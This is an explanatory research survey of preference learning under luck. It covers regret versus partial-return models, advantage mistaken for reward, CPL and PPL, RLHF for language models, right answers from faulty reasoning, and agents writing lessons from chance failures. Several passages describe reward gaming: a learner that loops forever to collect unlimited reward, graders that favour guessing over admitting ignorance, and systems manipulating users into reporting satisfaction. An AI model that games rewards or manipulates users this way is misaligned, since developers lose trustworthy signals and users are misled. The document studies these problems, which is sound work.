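In the tunnel experiment's one significant result, answers to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" fitted the regret model better than the control group's answers did, although the researchers had chosen the question to encourage a different model. The main text gives p < 0.05 for this result, but an appendix gives p < 0.01.

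One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the phrase "to start with" makes people imagine setting off. They would then be thinking about a decision still to come, and the luck of one trip would matter less. In Martin and Cushman's dice game, people choosing a partner for the next round also paid less attention to the result. If this explanation is right, designers could get better labels by asking people what the system should do next instead of how well it did.

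The ten people who saw the "start with" question may instead have been more careful or better at the task, in which case the wording did nothing to make them ignore luck. In the tunnel experiment, their answers had the lowest loss under both the regret model and the change in expected return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this pattern should appear if one group merely understood the task's rewards better, and they defend their experiments on showing, training and rewording by pointing out that it did not appear there.

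Another reason for caution is that three sets of answers and two models meant at least four comparisons with the control group. If none of the questions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance of at least one below 0.01 would be about 4%.

The significance test also treats every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50 and one person's answers tend to be similar. A group of ten can therefore look unusual because of just two or three members. The same problem affects the training and rewording experiments, but it matters less for their largest shifts, such as the rise from 60.0% to 86.3%.

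### What a clearer test would need

The evidence that people look ahead is fairly strong, at least for short trips on small grids. The regret model outperformed the partial return model in the delivery study and in each new control group on a task without chance. The evidence on luck comes from 30 people and one map, and it does not favour either model. A study designed around luck could provide much better evidence without costing much more.

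A test with human trainers would need pairs of clips in which the better decision had the worse result. Baron and Hershey had people rate the same decision with a good and a bad result, but such pairs are less useful for comparisons. A trainer who cares mainly about the decision might use the result to break the tie, and would then make the same choice as a trainer who cares only about results. In the simplified tunnel case, the informative pair shows the van entering the tunnel and coming out 12 moves away in one clip, and driving on in the other.

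The number of trainers matters more than the number of pairs each one labels. Suppose half of all trainers judge by the decision and half by the result, and each always sticks to the same standard. In a sample of ten trainers, the share who judge by the result would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, no matter how many pairs each labelled. With 100 trainers it would fall to 5 points, even if each labelled only one pair.

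The stakes should vary too. A tunnel makes a trip a few moves longer or shorter, whereas the patients in the medical cases lived or died. People might overlook a small piece of bad luck and still condemn a decision that ended in disaster. Putting a sheep at one of the exits would raise the stakes to 50, but researchers would then have to change the attention check that both studies used. It removes everyone who ever prefers a clip that ends at a sheep to one that doesn't. A trainer who judged purely by regret would do that when a good decision led to the sheep by bad luck, so the check would exclude the people the study was meant to find.

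Participants would also need to know the odds, preferably stated as an average for each choice, so that wrong answers about the decision would be less likely to come from poor arithmetic. A second group could judge the same choices before seeing where the van came out. If the two groups answered differently, seeing the result must have changed the first group's judgement.

Teaching people the rewards is harder to avoid, because without it researchers cannot tell which answers follow which model, but it limits what the results mean. In both studies, participants judged a van's profit by someone else's price list, on a map that showed everything that mattered. A person training a household robot has their own views about a broken plate, may not know how likely the breakage was, and may be annoyed about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people changed their answers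 when they believed they were training an AI system. Such trainers might judge reckless choices that turned out well more harshly than the participants in these studies did, because they would have a reason to discourage them, or they might punish accidents for the same reason.

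## Learning a policy directly from regret, and mistaking advantage for reward

In the swap test with simulated trainers, software that assumed partial return still learned fairly well from labels based on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a later paper led by Knox, explains why this works and when it fails. The explanation also suggests that software could skip the reward function and learn how to act directly from the labels.

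### What the software learns by mistake

The partial return and regret preference models differ only in whether they add up the reward or the optimal advantage of each step. If trainers judge by regret, fitting the partial return model therefore produces an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is then mistakenly used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Treating advantage as reward does no harm if the advantage is estimated exactly. Suppose a vehicle in a corridor loses 1 per move. A depot seven moves ahead gives a reward of 10, a depot one move behind gives nothing, and reaching either one ends the trip. Driving ahead is worth 10 − 7 = 3 and turning back is worth −1, so entering the near depot has an advantage of −1 − 3 = −4. Every move towards the far depot has an advantage of 0. Further along the corridor, backing up one cell has an advantage of −2, because the vehicle uses one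 move to back up and another to return.

If the vehicle receives these advantages as rewards, it collects 0 by driving to the far depot and less than 0 by doing anything else. In any task, no advantage is above zero, so no run can total more than zero, and only runs made up entirely of best actions total exactly zero.

In practice the estimate can be off by a constant. As with partial return, comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal the error, but it matters once reinforcement learning compares trips of different lengths:

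| Error added to every step | Total for the far depot | Total for the near depot | Average per move for driving back and forth | What the vehicle learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | Drive to the far depot |
| −1 | −7 | −5 | −2 | Stop early at the near depot |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Drive back and forth forever |

An error of −1 makes each move appear to carry a penalty, so the vehicle ends its trip with the smallest total penalty it can. With an error of 1.5, it can collect unlimited reward by never finishing.

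Letting some clips run past the end of a trip fixes this. The researchers add an absorbing state, an imaginary place where the vehicle stays after finishing and always receives 0. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle reaching the far depot in one move and then waiting for two steps, while another shows three correct moves along the corridor. Neither contains a mistake, so a trainer who judges by regret prefers each half the time. Software with an error of 1.5 gives the first clip 1.5 and the second 4.5, and predicts that the trainer will choose the second 95% of the time. The software predicts an even split only when its error is zero, so training on these comparisons pushes the error towards zero. Knox and colleagues had used the same kind of clip to help their partial return learner.

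The researchers tested this in 30 random grid worlds, with error-free regret labels on three-step segments. Including the extra clips significantly improved the policies produced by treating the learned advantage as a reward, except with the smallest dataset of 300 labels. A figure caption attributes the improvement to a different method, but this contradicts the text and looks like a mistake. The highest learned advantage in each state moved closer to zero but didn't always reach it, so some bias towards finishing or not finishing remained.

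*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* also tests how often that bias matters, using 1,080 runs in 90 grids of at most ten cells. It compares reinforcement learning on the learned advantage with taking the action whose learned advantage is highest. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the vehicle should finish its trip and whether some loop had a positive total. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal. The mistake was usually harmless, but the test covered only small grids without chance.

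### Choosing the action with the highest advantage

The talk slides for *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* advise against using advantage as a reward, though they add that doing so is less harmful than the researchers had expected. The researchers recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. A constant error raises every action's advantage equally, so it can't change which action ranks first. In the corridor, the move ahead beats the near depot by 4 in all three rows of the table.

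In 100 grid worlds, the researchers learned advantages from 100,000 error-free labels. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster when it used these advantages as rewards than when it used the true reward, because an advantage shows immediately whether a move was right, while a reward may arrive much later. Simply choosing the move with the highest learned advantage did even better, because the vehicle didn't have to make mistakes while learning by trial and error.

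Two arguments favor keeping the reinforcement learning step. First, the preprint notes that software built for partial return can perform well whichever way trainers judge. If the trainers in the corridor judged by partial return, the software would learn that every ordinary move is worth −1. Picking the highest number would not help the vehicle choose a direction at its starting point, where both score −1, but reinforcement learning could still plan a route to the depot that gives a reward. Second, the preprint acknowledges that a reward function may carry over better when the environment changes. In the running example of the gamble, an advantage of −1 is correct only while the chance of winning is 60%.

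### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train the policy directly on the preferences, without first learning a reward or an advantage. Their method, CPL, relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which encourages the system to vary its choices by giving it a larger bonus for less likely actions. The bonus for taking action a in state s is −α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes that action and α sets how much variety is worth.

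The derivation has four steps:

1. With this bonus, the best policy takes better actions more often instead of always taking the top one. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α), where Q* now includes future bonuses.
2. The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the value of the state V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/α). Dividing by the sum then gives π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/α).
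3. The difference in square brackets is the optimal advantage, so taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).
4. The regret model compares sums of advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives a preference model that contains only the policy:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Σ log π(a | s) over σ₁ − Σ log π(a | s) over σ₂]))

Training then adjusts π to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of actions in preferred segments relative to actions in rejected ones. "Contrastive" refers to this pairing of a preferred segment with a rejected one.

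In the running gamble, a trainer who judges by regret prefers the safe clip 73.1% of the time. With α = 1, the policy that predicts these labels chooses the safe action 73.1% of the time and gambles 26.9% of the time. With α = 0.1, the value Hejna and colleagues used in their main robot experiments, the same labels produce a policy that gambles about once in 22,000 choices. (The best action's advantage is now slightly below zero, because always taking that action would give up the bonus, but it approaches zero as α shrinks.)

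CPL also avoids the constant error, because with α = 1, adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by about 4.5, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited labels from a trainer who follows the logistic regret model.

With limited data, however, the labels may not cover every action. In one of their examples, a state has three actions and the labels compare only the first two, each preferred equally often. A policy that gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits the labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action nobody has judged. To discourage this, the researchers multiply the rejected segment's total by a number below 1, usually 0.5. The loss then falls when the actions in both segments become more likely, which keeps the policy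 closer to behaviour in the data.

### Tests on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They recorded 2,500 episodes per task from imperfect policies, cut out segments of 64 steps, and used a fully trained policy to estimate each segment's regret and label pairs of segments. One dataset compared every pair of 2,500 segments, while the other had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons.

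The main baseline learned a reward function by assuming that the labels came from partial return, then ran reinforcement learning on the recorded data. Because the labels came from regret, it used an estimate of the advantage as its reward, which is the mistake described above. When the robot received positions as numbers, CPL did better on five of the six tasks with the 10,000 comparisons. When it received camera images, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one with the densely compared segments, but the two methods were about equal with the sparser labels. Training on images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 for the baseline, and CPL's networks had 2.1 million parameters, compared with the baseline's 9.6 million.

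The tasks did not test whether CPL can ignore luck. The researchers varied the robot's starting position and the goal between episodes, but they made the goal visible to the policy specifically to remove randomness from the reward. They also calculated regret from the change in expected return, a shortcut that is valid only when the result of each action is certain. Using it in a task that involves chance would mean training CPL on lucky results.

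A smaller test used human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 labels per dataset. That was too few for CPL alone, so the researchers first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label more pairs. CPL scored far higher than the other methods on one of the four datasets and nearly tied with the best method on another. On a third it scored 48.3, compared with 71.6 and 76.6 for two methods that learned rewards. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in that dataset didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them with rules planned in advance. If so, the result shows that a wrong assumption about how the trainer forms preferences can lower a method's score even when outcomes don't depend on luck.

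### When later behaviour was poor

CPL scores an action by what would follow if every later decision were optimal. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that recorded behaviour often comes from mediocre policies. They argue that a method that ignores this can wrongly treat the effects of later bad decisions as chance in the environment, a problem they call likelihood mismatch.

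Suppose the right-hand road is worth 4 to a vehicle that drives well afterwards but 1 to one that drives badly, while the left-hand road is worth 2 to either. A trainer who sees a bad driver take the right-hand road may expect a poor result and prefer a clip of the left-hand road. Software that assumes good driving would infer that the left-hand road is better. If other trainers see good drivers and prefer the right-hand road, the software receives contradictory labels for the same choice and can only attribute them to randomness.

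Cho and colleagues' method, PPL, attaches to each segment a label identifying the policy that produced it. Their score replaces Q*, the action's value with optimal behaviour afterwards, with Q^π, its value if that policy carries on. They prove that

Q^π(s, a) − V*(s) = α [ log π*(a | s) − D(s, a) ]

The first term on the right is CPL's score. D(s, a) is the expected total difference between the recorded policy and the optimal one over all later steps, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. In the road example, leaving out the bonus for variety, the bad driver's clip scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the left-hand road scores 2 − 4 = −2. The trainer therefore prefers the left-hand road, but the software can attribute the bad driver's shortfall of 3 to later driving and still learn that the right-hand road is better.

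In principle, a lucky result doesn't affect the score, because Q^π is an expected value and so averages over chance. In practice, calculating D exactly would mean running the recorded policy many times from every step, so Cho and colleagues estimate it from the steps that follow in the same segment. If those steps depended on luck, the estimate would too.

It is also unclear whether trainers judge this way. If a policy is bound to make a mistake later, the mistake lowers Q^π at every earlier step, so the score can count it several times, whereas the regret defined by Knox and colleagues counts it once. Cho and colleagues used simulated labels, so their results can't show which definition fits people better.

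They tested PPL on the same six robot tasks. Some datasets came from one kind of policy, and others from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table gives the success rates, averaged here over the six tasks.

| Recorded behaviour | Comparisons | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of policy | Every pair | 63% | 51% | 68% |
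| One kind of policy | One per segment | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies | Every pair | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies | One per segment | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and beat the reward-learning method in 14. Its lead over the reward-learning method came mainly from three tasks, and it always did worse than that method at opening a door. But it used only about 6.3% as many parameters.

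More surprisingly, CPL did worse than the reward-learning method in 23 of the 24 combinations, although Hejna and colleagues had usually found the opposite. Cho and colleagues say their labels may have been noisier, because they skipped a step that Hejna and colleagues used to make the regret estimates more accurate. Every method in the table used the same labels, so CPL may be more sensitive to errors in them, which would be a serious drawback with human trainers. But the two studies also prepared their data differently, which could explain the conflicting results.

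When the policy that produced a segment is unknown, PPL can assume one that was certain to take the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance only slightly when the segments came from one kind of policy, but much more when they came from a mix. Cho and colleagues conclude that without policy labels it is harder to tell poor behaviour from environmental chance. However, their description of these tasks mentions no random outcomes, so the experiment shows that policy labels help when behaviour is mixed but doesn't test whether they help when outcomes depend on chance.

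In later work, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents a version of CPL that measures the policy against a reference policy, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* adopts CPL to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* builds on PPL but argues that regret is worth using even when nothing is random. *SP3O*, whose score lies between partial return and regret, also uses no reward model.

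### When the labels already contain luck

All these derivations assume the trainer judges decisions. If the trainer judges results instead, the software cannot detect this and treats the luck in the labels as evidence about the decision.

In the running gamble, a trainer who judges by results prefers the risky clip in 59.6% of comparisons with the safe one. CPL can predict this share only by making the risky action more likely than the safe one:

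α log[π(risky) / π(safe)] = ln(0.596 / 0.404) ≈ 0.39

With α = 1, the policy gambles 59.6% of the time. With α = 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^3.9, or about 49, so it gambles 98% of the time. A small α is meant to make the policy commit to the better action, but gambling is the worse action here.

PPL learns the same policy. Nothing happens after the gamble, so there is no later behaviour to correct for and D is zero. The policy label records who chose to gamble, so it is the same for winning and losing clips.

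The table compares the methods assuming unlimited labels that follow the logistic formula. Under that assumption, a partial return learner that gives each result its own reward can still turn down the gamble.

| Method | Trainer judges by regret | Trainer judges by results |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest learned advantage | Safe | Gamble |
| CPL or PPL, with α = 0.1 | Gamble about once in 22,000 choices | Gamble 98% of the time |
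| Learn a reward for each result, then use reinforcement learning | Safe | Safe |

Longer clips don't solve this problem for CPL. A reward function can credit a win one step late by assigning a high reward to the winning state. A policy can't do this, because its action probabilities in that state must add up to 1 whether the state is good or bad. This requirement protects CPL from constant errors, but it also prevents CPL from representing winning as better than losing.

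CPL starts to favour the gamble once about 71% of trainers judge by results, the same threshold as for the regret learner in the earlier simulation. A small α makes the change abrupt. With α = 0.1, the policy gambles about 6% of the time if half the trainers judge by results and about 93% of the time if 90% do.

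## Language models: lucky answers and single-response feedback

Developers also train chatbots to choose the action with the highest learned score. Annotators usually compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a score to the annotators' choices and treat it as a reward. The state is the prompt and any earlier conversation, and the action is a whole response, so each segment is a single step.

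The models of human judgement differ little on segments this short. Both responses start from the same state, so its value cancels when they are compared. If the conversation ends after the response, there is no future value to add either. Partial return, regret, change in expected return and bootstrapped return then all predict the same preference, based only on the rewards of the two responses.

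The scores differ once the conversation can continue. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and answering at once earns 2 and ends the conversation. Asking what the user means earns nothing now but allows an answer worth 5 on the next turn. A trainer who judges by partial return prefers the immediate answer 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the clarifying question 95% of the time, because answering at once earns 3 less than asking first.

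### The discount factor

*Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* is the title of a talk in which Knox (2023) argues that developers have misdescribed what they learn from such comparisons. The argument uses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later rewards:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

If the learned score is a reward, choosing the response with the highest immediate reward is guaranteed to be optimal only if γ is zero, meaning future rewards don't count. With γ = 0.9, the immediate answer has the higher reward but is worth only 2, while the clarifying question is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* calls the choice of zero unexplained, since a conversation has many turns. The comparisons can't justify it either, because a one-step segment contains only an immediate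 reward and the fitted reward is therefore the same whatever γ is.

If the learned score is instead the optimal advantage, the clarifying question scores 0 and the immediate answer scores 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. Both scores already account for future rewards, so picking the higher one is optimal without setting γ to zero. The code is the same under either interpretation.

The interpretation matters if developers change the procedure. Knox points out that if annotators compared stretches of several responses, partial return with γ = 0 would ignore every response after the first. Developers might also want a true reward function so that a model could learn from the long-term results of its conversations. The regret model offers a way to learn one, but the computation it needs is difficult for a large language model.

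Knox hypothesises that annotators judge by regret, and that this helps explain why the training works so well. The derivation shows only that the existing practice would be consistent if they did. The human evidence for regret comes from a delivery game without chance. An annotator who simply liked quick answers would produce a score that favours them.

### When the model uses tools

Many language models now act over several steps, searching the web, running programs or questioning a user, and the same action can have different results. An agent that overwrites a file without making a copy usually saves a little time and occasionally destroys a day's work. An annotator who reads the finished transcript sees which happened, just as a trainer sees whether the gamble won. The preference models again make different predictions, and an annotator who judges by results may approve of skipping the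 copy if no work was lost.

Setting γ to zero is also harder to defend here, because the benefit of making a copy or running a test comes several steps later. With hindsight feedback, the annotator sees those later effects, but the outcome of a single simulated future still depends partly on luck.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

On questions with a fixed answer, luck usually takes another form, in which the model reasons incorrectly but still gets the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Asked how many masks he uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

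The study compared outcome-based feedback, which checks only the final answer, with process-based feedback, which covers each step. The process-based methods either imitated human-written solutions or used labels from annotators, who marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. To measure faulty reasoning, annotators then checked each trained model's solutions to 200 school maths problems it had answered correctly.

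| Training | How software picked one of 96 solutions | Faulty reasoning among correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 3.5% | 14.1% |
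| Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on final answers | The same kind of reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers, but more of the correct answers had faulty reasoning after outcome-based training. The rates of faulty reasoning are imprecise. Counting only mistakes that both annotators found would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting mistakes that either annotator found would raise it to 31.7%.

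The last row is more surprising because that reward model was trained without step labels, only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Its predictions still agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, a bad method can reliably earn good ratings, for example when a system manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

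### How common it is in recent models

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists checked most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error.

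Only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model was asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It correctly said that the mute lowers the frequency, but it gave the fall in amplitude as the reason, when the cause is the added mass. The other 22 errors were in side remarks, in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations that did not affect the answer. Real luck therefore accounted for about 1% of the correct answers, although two cases are too few for a reliable rate.

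Other studies report much higher figures because they count more kinds of answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from guessing, numerical search or other shortcuts. Shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. But some of these shortcuts involve no luck. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes with a given product, tested numbers near the product's sixth root until the multiplication worked. This proves the answer but avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

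Their automatic judge is also unreliable. It found 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified, and the published rates imply that experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used another automatic score and reported flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, but it tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

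Some apparently lucky answers may come from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which a small model suddenly wrote the correct result after confused reasoning. They had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of problems with these sudden jumps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. The possible answers were too varied for blind guessing to explain this.

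Larger models made similar mistakes on 32 questions for which the small model's correct answers had all relied on faulty reasoning. Annotators rejected the reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates are not typical.

### A lucky guess and a random consequence

A language model's guess differs from the gamble in the running example because a fixed question has a fixed answer, so submitting the same response again gets the same mark. If we treat the whole response as one action, its luck term is zero.

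Using regret therefore can't remove this kind of luck. If only the final answer earns reward, a correct guess has no regret. A false step partway through a solution also has no regret if a perfect continuation could still reach the right answer. To discourage faulty reasoning, trainers have to reward sound reasoning itself, for example with the step labels.

A guess can still be a gamble for a model that is uncertain of the answer. Suppose it guesses correctly on 60% of a certain kind of question, and a right answer helps the user by 5 while a wrong one harms the user by 10. Guessing is worth −1 on average, so the model should answer "I don't know", which is worth 0. A grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else would give guessing an average score of 0.6 and "I don't know" a score of 0, so training would favour guessing.

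Repeated grading reduces the effect of luck when sound reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a common training method. The software generates a group of responses to one question and marks each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. It then subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

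Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, and let c and f be the chances that sound and faulty reasoning reach the right answer. For large groups, the average results are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(c − f) / σ

faulty reasoning: −p(c − f) / σ

Suppose half the responses reason soundly, with c = 0.9 and f = 0.25. The average mark is 0.575 and σ is about 0.49. A response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets about +0.86, so training reinforces it. But three-quarters of the responses with faulty reasoning reach a wrong answer and get about −1.16, which brings the average for faulty reasoning to −0.66.

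The proof treats all faulty reasoning as one class, so it doesn't show that training can reward particular faulty methods. A rare shortcut that is right 80% of the time would get about +0.46 on average in the same group, because the average mark is only 0.575. If no response reasons soundly, p is zero and training does not discourage faulty reasoning as a whole, but favours whichever faulty method is right most often. Memorised answers are a worse problem because they can be right every time.

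Experiments give mixed evidence on whether training on final answers leads to sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way produced correct reasoning more often than the model it started from, as judged by a smaller model. Mang and colleagues found many faulty solutions after similar training and replaced the reward with one that scores the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. The share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that their model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

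Good reasoning can also get bad marks. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or defective for 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) warns that training on such questions could penalise correct reasoning. Repeating a question won't average out this label noise, because the official answer stays wrong.

### Models that judge reasoning

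Developers could use language models instead of human annotators to check reasoning, but knowing the answer can affect a model's judgement too. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. They found that having the answer helped the models catch errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but they found no evidence that it helped when the final answer was right.

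The researchers then gave seven of these models a false official answer that matched a solution's wrong conclusion. The share of faulty solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had previously located the first error exactly, but the models passed 98 of those solutions when given the false answer.

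This resembles outcome bias, but the prompt described the answer as correct, and trusting a reliable answer is reasonable. In training, however, such a judge would approve a lucky answer because it mostly checks conclusions. A developer could have the model judge the reasoning before showing it the answer, much as a human trainer could judge a gamble before seeing the result.

### Lessons that models write for themselves

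Some AI agents write notes about their past runs and read them before similar tasks. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, preprint, October 2026) tested whether chance results influence later decisions through such notes. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In logs of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, the better tool worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

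For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The log was long enough that one more failure still left the better tool well ahead.

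When the better tool failed by chance and the 11 models read a lesson written from that failure, they chose the worse tool in the next run 11.6% of the time on average. They did so 0.4% of the time when they instead read either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect, because the models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

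Most of the effect came from tasks whose log didn't include whether failures were independent. In those tasks, a failure could be reasonable evidence that the better tool had just broken. When the log included the fact that failures were independent, the effect was 4 percentage points instead of 18. That smaller effect is clearly a mistake, because the better tool was still the right choice.

The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, whether they were given the lesson or the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small increases that did not pass the study's strictest test. The other six models were clearly affected, and the table shows how often they chose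 the worse tool after a chance failure.

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Lesson written with neutral instruction | Lesson written with decision-quality instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
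| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The decision-quality instruction was for the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. It lowered the average across all 11 models from 11.6% to 7.5%, but had no effect for Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction was the same after success and failure and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. It lowered the average to 3.1%.

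The original instructions may have caused part of the problem. Under them, the writer must explain after a failure why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the decision was flawed. The lesson also repeated news of the failure, and Nakayashiki did not test a note that reported it without giving advice. Language models did most of the work on the study, including the analysis and the reviews, and no outside human reviewer had assessed it.

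The study suggests that replacing human trainers with models would not reliably keep luck out of the labels. Toubia and colleagues' simulated survey participants showed no outcome bias when they rated a heart operation, but some models in this study wrote misleading lessons from a single failure. Bad luck had a larger effect than good luck, as in Cushman and colleagues' dice game, so a model that labelled behaviour in the same way could teach a system to avoid risks worth taking. The study did not test human feedback or reward learning directly, since nobody compared or rated behaviour and no software fitted a reward function.

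Before relying on a model's labels, a developer could test whether luck affects them. The developer would ask the model to compare the same risky action with a safe one twice, once after the risky action won and once after it lost, stating the odds both times. If the model's preference changed with the result, its labels would partly reflect luck.
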